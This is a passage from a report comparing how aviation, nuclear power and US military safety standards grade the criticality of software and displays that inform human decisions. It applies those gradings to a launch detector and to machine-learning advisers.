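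### The same grades for ACAS X

ACAS Xa, part of the ACAS X family of systems, is TCAS II's successor for airliners. It chooses manoeuvres with what Maggard calls "optimized resolution logic" instead of the older rule-based approach. It also uses additional position data and should issue fewer unnecessary alerts.

The levels are no lower for ACAS Xa, which uses the new logic. The FAA's standard for it classes incorrect and missing RAs as hazardous and false RAs as major. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the same classes in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), and classed a loss of function that the crew know about as minor. EASA would also accept a higher probability than usual for the hazardous conditions, subject to its agreement. It uses the FAA's encounter rates.

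Separate classes for false and incorrect RAs are an improvement on the older standards. EASA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Airborne Equipment, TCAS II* (2009) classed failure of the whole function as hazardous, so an assessor who followed it would not have learned that one kind of wrong advice is worse than another.

### Lower levels for terrain warnings

Before 1975, the world's commercial jets had about eight accidents a year in which a crew in control of the aircraft unintentionally flew it into the ground, water or an obstacle. The first ground proximity warnings cut that rate sharply. Modern terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) also compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map, so they can warn of a mountain ahead.

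Terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) come in three classes. Airliners carry Class A, which includes a terrain display. Class B is for smaller turbine aircraft, and Class C is for small aircraft that do not have to carry TAWS. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017) rates false warnings, silent loss and misleading information as major for Classes A and B, and as minor for Class C. Loss of the function in itself is minor for all three.

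The software must meet at least the level that matches the failure classification, which means Level C for Class A and B equipment and Level D for Class C. The milder grade for loss of function doesn't lower the level required for airliner equipment, because the same software can also produce a false warning.

The FAA's guidance from 2000 limits how often an installed terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) may fail on large aeroplanes. Loss of all functions may occur at a rate of up to 1e-3 per flight hour. False alerts, silent failures and misleading displays are each limited to 1e-4 per flight hour, although the TAWS unit alone has to meet 1e-5.

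The table compares these systems with TCAS I, a simpler collision warning system that gives traffic advisories but doesn't recommend a manoeuvre. The TCAS I classes come from EASA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Airborne Equipment, TCAS I* (2018). The letters are the matching software levels.

| System | Wrong or misleading output | Silent loss or missing alert | Loss the crew know about |
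|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Incorrect RA: hazardous (B) | Hazardous (B) | Minor (D) |
| ACAS Xa | Incorrect RA: hazardous (B); false RA: major (C) | Hazardous (B) | Minor (D) |
| TCAS I | Major (C) | No separate class | Minor (D) |
| TAWS, Classes A and B | Major (C) | Major (C) | Minor (D) |
| TAWS, Class C | Minor (D) | Minor (D) | Minor (D) |

### What happens when the pilot obeys

The consequences of obeying a wrong alert explain much of the table. A pilot who obeys an incorrect RA moves closer to a real aircraft with perhaps 20 seconds left. Obeying a false RA, which warns of an aircraft that isn't there, is less directly dangerous, and its class is one step lower. It can still cause harm, because the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude and may approach other traffic, and an abrupt manoeuvre can injure people on board.

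A false terrain warning is similar to a false RA. The pilot normally climbs, which disrupts the flight but usually takes the aircraft away from the ground. Both have the same class, even though the two systems use different sensors and warn of different dangers. Neither regulator gives this similarity as its reason, but it fits the classes well.

### How much choice does the pilot have?

Pilots have little freedom to reject an RA, and the collision near Überlingen in southern Germany shows why. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were converging at the same altitude. A controller told the Tupolev to descend. Its TCAS then called for a climb, while the 757's TCAS called for a descent. The 757's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on both aircraft died.

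Both RAs were correct and would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. One crew followed the controller's instruction instead, so the other crew's correct response took its aircraft towards the collision. A pilot who weighs an RA against other advice can therefore remove the protection for both aircraft.

The FAA now advises crews to respond to an RA with an "instinctive, immediate reaction". TCAS needs the initial response within five seconds. An RA takes precedence over a controller's instructions. The crew may depart from the RA if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. The FAA acknowledges that crews may not have time to work out that an RA is false.

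Pilots have more freedom with a traffic advisory. They should look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible RA, but should not leave their assigned path based on the advisory alone. This may explain why misleading information from TCAS I is classified as major while an incorrect RA is classified as hazardous. The number of people at risk may also account for some of the difference, because US rules allow TCAS I on passenger aircraft with 10 to 30 seats and require TCAS II on large turbine aircraft.

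EASA's proposal contains another sign that the pilot gets little credit for checking an RA. It allows the autopilot to fly the manoeuvre, and notes that this removes any delay from the crew's reaction. The table of failure classes is the same whether a person or the autopilot responds, though a separate standard covers the connection to the autopilot.

An incorrect RA is classified as hazardous and a false terrain warning as major, but the crew's freedom to refuse a warning cannot explain the difference. Crews are expected to act first on both. When a terrain alert sounds, the FAA wants them to carry out the required procedure before they consult the terrain display.

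### Do other cues lower the level?

TCAS gets credit for independent information only in the probability limits, but for terrain warnings, such information may also have influenced the class. Terrain is fixed, and pilots have charts, minimum safe altitudes and an altimeter to stay clear of it, whereas another aircraft can appear where nobody expected it. This could be why a silent TAWS failure is classed as major and a missing RA as hazardous, even though either could kill everyone on board.

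The FAA's terrain standard doesn't give this reason, and the cues are not fully independent. TAWS can take its position and altitude from the same navigation equipment the pilots use, so one error could mislead both. Other cues also don't explain why Class C equipment has a lower level, since a pilot in a small aircraft doesn't generally have better information than an airline crew. A more likely reason is that small aircraft carry fewer people. The FAA may also want to keep the equipment affordable for owners who could choose to fly without it.

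### The rule behind the levels

The best general rule from these cases is that the level depends on how much harm wrong advice would probably do if the crew believed it. The word "advisory" does not affect the level, since resolution advisories need Level B software while terrain warnings need only Level C.

The word "probably" in this rule affects which level applies. A mid-air collision is catastrophic, so the worst result of an incorrect RA would call for Level A. The regulators classified it as hazardous, perhaps because most encounters would not end in a collision even after a wrong manoeuvre. The FAA's figure of one potential threat every ten hours near airports supports this, since collisions are far rarer than potential threats.

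The rule is weaker when a system fails to give an alert. Believing that no alert means no danger can be fatal with either system, but regulators classify this failure differently for each. They consistently give a lower grade to a loss that the crew know about, except for Class C terrain equipment, where every failure is already graded minor.

The relatively mild grade given to a false RA or a false terrain warning would not automatically suit a false launch warning. A pilot who believes a false terrain warning climbs, usually into empty sky, but leaders who believe a false launch warning may order a real nuclear strike. A false launch warning is therefore closer to an incorrect RA, in that the response itself causes the catastrophe. The missile-warning officer has an advantage over the pilot because attack assessment requires the officer to question the report before passing on a judgment.

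## How do nuclear power rules classify information that operators act on?

Nuclear regulators require some control-room displays to be as well protected as the equipment that shuts down the reactor, and let others run on ordinary computers. The classification depends mainly on whether operators could carry out a necessary safety task without the display. Cockpit warnings seem to be graded mostly by the harm that wrong advice could do, so the nuclear rules give an engineer another way to grade a launch detector.

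### How plants grade their functions

IEC 61226, the international standard for grading a nuclear plant's instruments and controls, has three categories. Category A functions, such as the automatic shutdown of the reactor, play the main part in preventing unacceptable consequences from an accident. Category B functions complement them, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. The 2009 edition included in category A the information that operators need for certain essential manual actions.

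SSG-30, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, covers plant equipment in general. Engineers using it categorize each function by the consequences if it fails when needed, how often the plant needs it, and how soon after an accident begins the plant needs it. A function that brings the reactor under control in the first minutes can therefore get a higher category than one that keeps it safe for weeks afterwards.

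US rules mainly divide equipment into safety-related and non-safety-related. Equipment is safety-related if, during and after the accidents the plant must withstand, the plant relies on it to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down safely or limit the release of radioactivity. Class 1E is the corresponding grade for electrical equipment.

For digital systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both whether a system is safety-related and whether its function is safety-significant. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) defines a function as safety-significant if its loss could seriously weaken the plant's layers of defence, reduce its safety margin or raise its risk. Systems that meet both conditions have high safety significance, those that meet only one have lower significance, and those that meet neither have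 the lowest.

Operators can affect this grade. One sign of high significance is that a failure could lead directly to an unacceptable accident because no other automatic system or validated manual action can provide the function. A validated manual action may therefore remove one reason for the top grade, which is a form of human mitigation credit, but the system may keep that grade for other reasons. The NRC gives the example of a safety-related chiller that cools the control room. Its failure matters less than a failure of the shutdown system because staff can control the temperature in other ways and can shut the plant down if necessary.

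### Readings that operators need for a required action

Automatic systems perform the first safety actions in most serious accidents. The NRC explained in its 1983 guidance on accident instruments that operators may have difficulty at the start of an accident working out what has happened and therefore what to do. For this reason, designers made the reactor shutdown, emergency cooling and some other actions automatic.

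Other actions remain manual, such as the response to a broken steam generator tube in a pressurised water reactor. Hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes in the steam generator, and if a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side. Operators have to work out which generator is leaking, isolate it and lower the reactor's pressure to slow the leak. They need readings such as the water level in each generator, and no automatic system performs all of these steps.

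A reading that operators act on can be a Type A variable, a term from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.97 and from IEEE 497, a standard by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. A Type A variable provides the primary information operators need for a specific, planned manual action that has no automatic equivalent and that the plant's safety systems depend on. IEEE's *Standard Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Generating Stations* (1981) already covered the minimum instruments that operators need for preplanned manual actions.

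Type A instruments must meet the strictest requirements. They have to survive earthquakes and the heat, steam and radiation of an accident, and they need reliable backup power. They also need duplicate channels, so that one fault cannot leave operators without the reading.

Duplicate channels may disagree, and IEEE 497 has separate criteria for this "information ambiguity". If the disagreement could lead operators to omit or defeat a safety function, they need further information to work out which reading is right, such as a third channel or a different measurement that should change in step with the first. A third source would similarly help a missile-warning officer whose satellite and radar disagree.

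Types B to E cover other accident readings, such as those that show whether the plant is achieving its main safety functions, whether the barriers around the fuel are in danger and how much radioactivity is escaping. Type F covers accidents that have already damaged the fuel. IEEE (2016) added it to the standard after several industry events, including the Fukushima accident.

The second and third revisions of the NRC guide contained a detailed list of variables to monitor. In the 2002 edition of its standard, IEEE replaced the list approach with selection criteria and tied the requirements for each type of variable to its importance. The NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) endorses the 2016 edition, with exceptions and clarifications.

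Because the rules use criteria rather than a fixed list, an instrument's grade depends on how operators use it. If a plant changes its emergency procedures so that operators must act on a reading they previously only consulted, the reading may become Type A even though the hardware is the same. A launch detector's status could change in the same way if crews first used its report as one source among several and later needed it before they could make an assessment.

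The American variable types do not correspond neatly to the international categories. IEC's *Criteria for accident monitoring instrumentation for nuclear power generating stations* (2017) adopts the IEEE standard, but users who follow the international framework need a companion report, IEC's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2017). That report offers only "possible mappings" between the variable types and the functions in a draft of IEC 61226.

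### A display that operators can manage without

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and then failed to close, letting water escape from the reactor's cooling circuit. A light in the control room went out because the valve had lost the signal holding it open, but operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the circuit, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

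The NRC concluded from the accident and the investigations that plants had to present information to operators more clearly. One result was the safety parameter display system (SPDS), a screen that brings the most important readings together. According to the NRC (1984), it must be convenient for operators and continuously show the information they need to judge the plant's safety quickly and reliably. At a minimum, the display covers critical functions including control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core and integrity of the cooling circuit.

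These functions are as important as any in the plant, but the display can have a lower grade. Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, the NRC's list of requirements after the accident, does not require the SPDS to meet Class 1E standards or keep working after any single failure. But it does require enough electrical isolation that a fault in the display cannot disturb the safety systems.

The SPDS can have the lower grade because it supplements other instruments in the control room, which show the same readings and are qualified for accidents. Procedures must cover the loss of the display, and operators must train for accidents with and without it.

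| | Type A instrument | Safety parameter display |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Provides a reading needed for a required manual action | Summarises the plant's safety status |
| If the function is lost | No automatic system performs the action instead | Operators turn to qualified instruments |
| Must tolerate a single failure | Yes | No |
| Must withstand accidents and earthquakes | Yes | No |
| Operator training | How to act on the reading | How to work with and without the display |

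Advice may have a lower grade only if the operators could do the job without it. This principle is sound for a display that goes blank, but it offers less protection against a display that is wrong, because operators who believe it have no reason to consult the other instruments. At Three Mile Island, the operators had other readings that pointed to a leak, but they did not connect them in time.

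### When a person may back up a computer

Nuclear plants use duplicate computers for protection, and one design error could disable them all. The NRC calls this a common-cause failure. It accepts that traditional analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, so it asks applicants to show instead that they can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that it would add little risk.

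One acceptable defence is a manual action. An applicant who wants credit for it has to meet four conditions, which Branch Technical Position 7-19, the 2024 guidance, sets out for the NRC's reviewers:

- An evaluation of human performance shows that the action is feasible and reliable.
- The equipment that supports the action is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system.
- Operators can reach this equipment during the event, and it is good enough to work in those conditions.
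- The displays and controls let operators keep the plant within its operating limits.

The second condition matters most for an advisory function. A manual switch is useless as a backup if its signal passes through the failed computer, so the NRC expects the switch to connect downstream of the vulnerable equipment. The condition also covers the displays operators rely on.

The backup does not have to be safety-related, but it must be of adequate quality. The NRC also normally requires independent displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most critical safety functions. An applicant may propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe.

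To meet these conditions in missile warning, a radar would have to detect the launch in a different way, send its report by a route that the detector's failure could not affect, and remain available during an attack.

### How much time do operators need?

A common convention in nuclear design is not to rely on operators for safety actions in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. Any safety action needed sooner must be automatic. The convention is simple and spares operators from diagnosing an accident in a hurry, but 30 minutes may be too short for some tasks and longer than necessary for others.

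For each operator action, the NRC's reviewers compare the time available with the time required. The time available comes from an analysis of the plant, such as how long the core would stay covered with water, and the time required comes from a study of the operators. An attachment to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), chapter 18 of its plan for reviewing reactor applications, describes the method. Applicants may use another method if they justify it.

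To estimate the time required, analysts divide the action into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking that a valve is open and starting a pump. They include the time for diagnosis, communication and walking to equipment. They may count only the displays and controls that would still work during the event, and they normally assume the smallest permitted crew.

The estimates can come from interviews, past events, computer models, expert panels or ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard on operators' response times. The NRC cautions that expert estimates can be biased. It accepts ANSI/ANS-58.8's way of dividing up a task but cautions that the standard's time intervals may be inaccurate because they were validated with analogue controls. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had a similar weakness because it relied on a reaction time from an earlier generation of cockpits.

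The analysts then add a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time that operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. This margin is modest, because a crew under stress may make more than one mistake.

In the NRC's method, the 30 minutes is the gap between the time available for an action and the time required. If the gap is smaller, reviewers look more closely, and the applicant should check the estimate with at least two methods before the final test. The NRC does not set a gap above which an action is exempt from review, because too many conditions can affect whether operators succeed.

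Suppose a plant has 40 minutes before an accident becomes serious, and analysts estimate that operators need 15 minutes. The gap is 25 minutes, so the action gets the closer review. If the worst single mistake would take 10 minutes to correct, every crew in the final test must finish in less than 30 minutes, and their average time must be no more than 15 minutes.

Attack assessment would always fall in the group that needs closer review, because the whole task takes minutes. When crews cannot perform an action in time, the NRC's remedy is to consider automating it. Automating a nuclear response would remove the human judgment that is supposed to prevent a mistaken launch, so a warning centre that failed the time test would need earlier or clearer information instead.

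### What the simulator test can establish

The final test uses a simulator that reproduces the particular plant in real time. At an operating plant, all the crews take part, and the operators who would normally perform the action do so in the test. They follow the plant's actual procedures. If the action backs up a digital protection system, the scenarios should include a range of digital failures and faults in the displays and controls.

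To pass, the crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. A single slow crew can therefore cause a failure, even if the average is good. If the crews fail, the applicant has to change the design or the way operators use it, then test again.

The NRC's check is stronger than Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, which left out the accompanying alarms. The NRC asks for realistic failures, and it wants the preliminary check done by people who did not make the original estimate. They are more likely to notice an unstated assumption.

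The test still cannot establish a low error rate. If a plant has six crews and tests each once, all six would pass about 9% of the time even if crews failed one time in three. The crews also know that they are in a simulator and that something is likely to go wrong. Passing is good evidence that ordinary crews can do the task in the time available, but weak evidence that they would fail only once in 100 or 1,000 real events.

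The NRC's approach avoids part of this problem by giving operator action a limited role. Operators are a second defence against digital common-cause failure, which the NRC already considers unlikely. Most advisory functions rely on people much more often. If a detector produced a false report every month, for example, its crew would have to catch each one.

### When operators stop using the fallback

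Operators who can work without a display when it is first installed may later lose that ability. The NRC recognises part of this problem in its reasons for reviewing equipment that is not safety-related. In a plant with integrated digital controls, operators respond to events with the ordinary control system if it is available. When it fails, they must switch to safety-related controls that they seldom use, and they may make more errors if the two systems have different designs.

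The NRC also notes that alarm systems and large overview screens are not safety-related, although they significantly help the crew diagnose problems and stay aware of the plant's state. The lower grade is based on the assumption that operators have other instruments to use. In daily practice, however, operators may use the lower-grade display first and check the other instruments only to confirm it, or not at all.

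Regular training without the display is the main protection against operators losing the ability to work without it. This training matters more over time, because newer operators may have no other experience of running the plant that way. The safety argument can therefore weaken even if the equipment is unchanged and the display works perfectly. Good reliability may even make the problem worse, since operators have fewer real occasions to use the fallback.

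The NRC expects plants to monitor, over the long term, the manual actions that a safety analysis relies on. Changes in equipment, procedures and training can affect operators' ability to perform them, so the plant needs a way to track performance and correct problems. It doesn't have to repeat the full simulator test periodically. It keeps the results on site for inspectors and doesn't have to report them.

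The NRC's monitoring guidance covers credited actions, such as starting a pump within 20 minutes. Operators' ability to judge the plant's condition without a convenient display is harder to define and easier to overlook. The NRC gives no figures for how quickly operators lose that ability, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In its staffing guidance, the NRC notes that too little work can cause inattention in highly automated plants, where operators mainly monitor. A warning centre in peacetime is similar, because its crews spend long periods watching for an event that almost never happens.

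### Software that recommends an action

The NRC's detailed guidelines for control-room design already include a part on software that advises operators (computerised operator support systems), and parts on alarms and computer-based procedures. AI systems could give broader advice, for example by naming the likely accident and recommending a procedure.

A lower grade would be harder to justify for an AI adviser of this kind than for the SPDS. Operators still have to interpret the readings that the SPDS collects, so they stay in practice, and if it fails they only need to find the same readings elsewhere. An adviser would do much of the interpretation for them. If it failed, they would have to find the readings and interpret them using a skill they might have stopped practising.

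Testing would probably not solve the problem. The NRC lets an applicant rule out a common design error through testing if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. This may be possible for a simple device, but an AI model that reads many sensors has far too many combinations to test. The applicant would need to show, for example, that a different system could perform the function or that operators could perform it manually without depending on the adviser.

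Connections to other equipment could also raise the level of scrutiny. If systems share data or computing resources, the NRC wants reviewers to use methods suited to the most safety-significant system. An advisory system that only received copies of sensor readings would be easier to defend than one that shared a computer with the protection system, even if both showed operators the same recommendation.

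The rules leave some flexibility. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved the wider use of risk estimates in decisions about common-cause failures, including decisions to omit a separate automatic backup. An applicant could therefore argue that an adviser's failure would add little risk. The applicant would still have to estimate how operators behave when the adviser is wrong, and a simulator test with a handful of crews could provide only a rough estimate.

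An advisory system can also become less accurate without stopping, perhaps because a sensor has drifted or some data is missing. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* concerns guidance for reviewing how such partial failures affect operators. Partial failures matter for AI advice because training operators to manage when a screen goes blank does not necessarily prepare them for a plausible but wrong recommendation.

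### False information and the safe response

Shutting the reactor down is usually a safe response to a doubtful alarm. An unnecessary shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the plant, but it seldom endangers the public. This is probably one reason the rules on manual action concentrate on whether operators can act in time.

The NRC recognises that false action and false information can be worse than no action. Its reviewers have to consider spurious operation, in which a design error starts equipment when it isn't needed. In one case the NRC describes, only one part of the emergency cooling starts, but the display shows that all of it has started. Operators may take longer to discover and correct this than if the cooling had not started at all.

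Simulator tests can include display faults, but the pass criteria measure how quickly operators complete the credited action, not how often they reject a false indication or refrain from an unnecessary action. The FAA's checks on pilots have a similar gap.

The nuclear principle can still help classify a launch detector. If crews can assess an attack in the time available using only radar and other sources, the detector resembles the SPDS, which supports giving it a lower criticality level. Otherwise, it resembles a Type A instrument and needs the strictest treatment. A warning centre could test this by running exercises for every crew with the detector switched off, and repeating them as staff and habits change.

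Those exercises would mainly show how well crews cope with a missed launch or a dead screen. To learn whether crews can tell false warnings from true ones, the centre would have to leave the detector on and mix convincing false reports with simulated attacks.

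## How does the US military safety standard classify software that informs a decision?

The US Department of Defense grades software by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over it, whereas nuclear regulators grade a display mainly by whether operators could manage without it. Software has less control when a person can intervene before the harm occurs, so the grade of a launch detector depends heavily on how an engineer describes the crew's role.

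The rules are in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the general safety standard for US military systems. It dates from 2012 and was still in use in May 2026, when an Air Force safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), referred to it. In a Pentagon briefing on the standard's future, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had identified 62 gaps. A joint working group was to recommend whether to revise the standard or adopt a non-government one.

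### Control in place of probability

Military engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of a mishap (an unintended harmful event) with its probability. Because the probability of software failure is hard to determine, they replace it with the software function's degree of control, which the standard divides into five software control categories.

| Category | Name | What the software does |
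|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a failure and step in before a mishap |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in; or displays information that requires an operator to take a predetermined action immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete; or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions. Both need independent backups for each hazardous condition |
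| 4 | Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant or time-sensitive information |

Severity has four classes. A single death or a loss of $10 million is enough for the catastrophic class. A matrix then combines severity with the control category to give a software criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

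| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, which is the minimum set of checks the program must carry out.

| Index | What the program must analyse | Safety testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
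|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | Not a safety matter |

A program that has not completed these checks can still field the software if a senior authority accepts the risk in the last column. Its manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for that authority. The standard requires a representative of the system's users to agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but not a Medium one. Rating software as less critical therefore reduces the users' say as well as the amount of checking.

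*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) criticises the standard for confusing two technical meanings of "risk", one of which is based on the five control categories. The standard states that its criticality matrix is not an assessment of risk, but the last column uses the same labels as the ordinary risk matrix, which combines severity with probability. A "High" in that column means that important checks are missing and is not based on an estimate of how often the software will cause harm.

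### Two ways to classify the launch detector

Suppose an engineer decides that the worst result of a wrong launch report is catastrophic. The detector's index is then 1 if the engineer classifies it as a semi-autonomous display, and 3 if the engineer classifies it as influential. The detector, the crew and the possible harm are the same in both cases, but an index of 3 doesn't require analysis of the design and code. Autonomous software also gets an index of 3 when its worst effect is an injury that keeps someone off work for a few days.

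The main argument for the semi-autonomous category is that the crew has only minutes to respond to a launch report. If the detector misses a launch, they may have no report to respond to. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, reserve the influential category for information that isn't time-sensitive and whose loss does not cause a mishap, so a launch report doesn't fit it.

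The phrase "predetermined action" is the hardest part of the category to apply in this case. An operator who must close a valve when a light comes on has a predetermined action, but the missile-warning officer has to judge the report and may conclude that it is false. The category fits better if the predetermined action is to begin an attack assessment, whatever its result.

Several points support the influential category. A false warning causes a mistaken nuclear strike only if people act on it, so the crew does not have to act to avoid that mishap. The detector's report may also be only one of several sources, and a national leader makes the final decision.

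However, this argument covers only false warnings and wrong descriptions of real launches. When the detector misses a real attack, the harm comes partly from nobody acting. Under the official guidance, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, 2018), engineers consider both loss and malfunction of each function and assign the worst severity. Tran and colleagues propose a similar rule for control categories, in which software that supports several functions takes the category with the most autonomy. If preventing a mistaken strike and alerting leaders to a real attack count as separate functions, this rule would put a detector that supports both in the semi-autonomous category.

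The standard's definitions create another problem for the influential label. Influential software generates "safety-related" information, a term that applies only where the worst outcome is marginal or negligible. Where the outcome could be catastrophic or critical, the term is "safety-critical". Read strictly, these definitions exclude the launch detector from the influential category, even though the matrix provides an index for influential software with catastrophic consequences.

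Navy safety engineers seem to read the standard this strictly. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) treat redundant fault tolerant as the safest category available for software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. That category gives an index of 2, so on their reading the choice of category moves the index by one step instead of two.

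The redundant category suits a detector that informs critical decisions, but only if the crew has several independent protections. Tran and colleagues require independent controllers to use different data, decide and act separately, and be built, operate and fail independently. A radar might meet these conditions, but an officer who sees only the detector's screen does not.

The standard may not cover this harm. Its 2012 definition of a mishap includes only unintentional death, injury and damage, but a nuclear strike ordered after a false warning would be deliberate, and so would an enemy attack that the detector missed. An assessor can reasonably extend the definition, since the error behind the strike would be unintentional, but should state that extension.

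### Credit before anyone tests the crew

The FAA lets a crew's response lower the severity assigned to a failure, but the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities calculate the index from the unmitigated severity, which is the harm that would follow without protective measures. They therefore give credit for human mitigation through the control category.

For catastrophic outcomes, the credit depends on the category the engineer chooses. A display classed as semi-autonomous gets none, because its index is 1, the same as for fully autonomous software. The redundant category gives one step of credit, and the influential category gives two.

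None of these steps depends on a measured error rate. Two warning centres could use the same detector and procedures, but crews at one might reject 99 of every 100 false warnings while crews at the other reject 50. The second centre would pass on 50 times as many false warnings, but an engineer who looks only at the category definitions would give both detectors the same index.

Tran and colleagues' worked example of car braking aids shows how assumptions about the driver affect the category. They classify adaptive cruise control, which slows the car when the vehicle ahead slows, as semi-autonomous because the driver must keep watching the road and can brake. Automatic emergency braking is autonomous because its design does not assume that the driver will see the obstacle. A third aid, which adds force when the driver brakes suddenly, is redundant fault tolerant because the driver starts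 the braking.

The example assigns these categories based on each person's role in the design. It does not measure how often drivers using cruise control notice that it has failed to slow the car. A driver's legal or procedural duty to watch the road is a reason to expect some checking, but it is little evidence of how reliable that checking is.

This approach can be defended on practical grounds. Engineers assign the categories early, when they may have no finished display or trained crew to test, but they can already see from the design whether a person or another sensor stands between the software and the harm. The standard also requires them to validate later that their protective measures are effective, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. A poor result could lead them to revise the category, but the category definitions set no minimum level of crew performance.

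Even the amount of time an operator needs is unclear. Under the definition for displays that require immediate action, the time available "does not exceed" the time required for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator never has time to spare and may have too little. The intended meaning is probably the opposite, since the display is meant to let the operator control the hazard. The NRC, by comparison, has applicants estimate both times and test real crews before it credits a manual action.

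Elsewhere, the standard gives low priority to safety measures that depend on people. Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, then change the design to reduce it, then add engineered safety features. Warning devices come next, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on this last group alone. If a crew's training to question reports is the only protection against a false launch warning, the design conflicts with that advice, whatever the detector's control category.

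Tran and colleagues also found that the standard and its supporting guides define the categories without explaining how to assess them. The Joint Services guide calls accurate assessment "imperative", but its instructions mainly refer engineers back to the definitions. Tran and colleagues propose treating every function as autonomous at first and lowering its control category only when the design meets the description of a less autonomous one. For the launch detector, an engineer who wanted a lower category because of the crew's role would have to show that the design meets that description.

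### Applying the standard to machine learning

In a conference talk, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) says that *MIL-STD-882E* gives no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force prepared a draft successor in January 2021, and Green quotes its cover letter, which called the existing standard "woefully lacking" on the subject. The draft included plans for a separate AI criticality matrix and index, both still under development.

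Engineers can still assign an index to a learned detector, because Nagy and Sivapragasam found that using machine learning does not change a function's severity, control category or index. The work the index requires is harder to do. Index 1 includes analysis of the code, such as checking that tests exercise each condition in the program and show that it can change the result. This analysis reveals little about a neural network, because its behaviour comes mostly from training. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the index 1 tasks would probably be impossible for such a function.

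The recommendation is to reduce the software's autonomy. Developers should first justify using machine learning instead of conventional code, then document whether a person or conventional equipment can check the output. In a fictional example, two robots carry hazardous packages and use a neural network to recognise the recipient. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic, so the developers would need to explain why nobody could check the recipient's identity first.

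This is good advice if the check is effective, but it also gives developers an incentive to overstate the check's effectiveness. Developers who place a person between the detector and the decision may be able to claim the redundant category and avoid a code analysis that they cannot perform. Adding a person does not make the detector more accurate, and the program has less evidence about the detector's errors than it would have for conventional software. The safety case therefore depends more on the person, but the standard does not set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

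The lower index does not solve the technical problem either. Index 2 requires design analysis, and Nagy and Sivapragasam say it is an open question what architecture, design or code analysis means when even the developer has limited understanding of the network. Index 3 drops design analysis but still requires architecture analysis and in-depth testing.

The Navy has worked on alternative tasks. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, lists fourteen tasks for AI functions across five stages of development. According to Green, the stages run from requirements to testing, and the number of tasks a program performs depends on the confidence required in the function. The tasks include questions that help developers evaluate the function's safety and reliability. For a neural network, they are more practical than conventional code analysis, but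 good answers would not establish an error rate.

Testing is also a problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs can be unpredictable, small changes in input can alter the result, and test teams may be unable to generalise from particular tests. The three most demanding indices all require in-depth safety testing, so a program cannot avoid this problem by moving its detector from index 1 to index 3.

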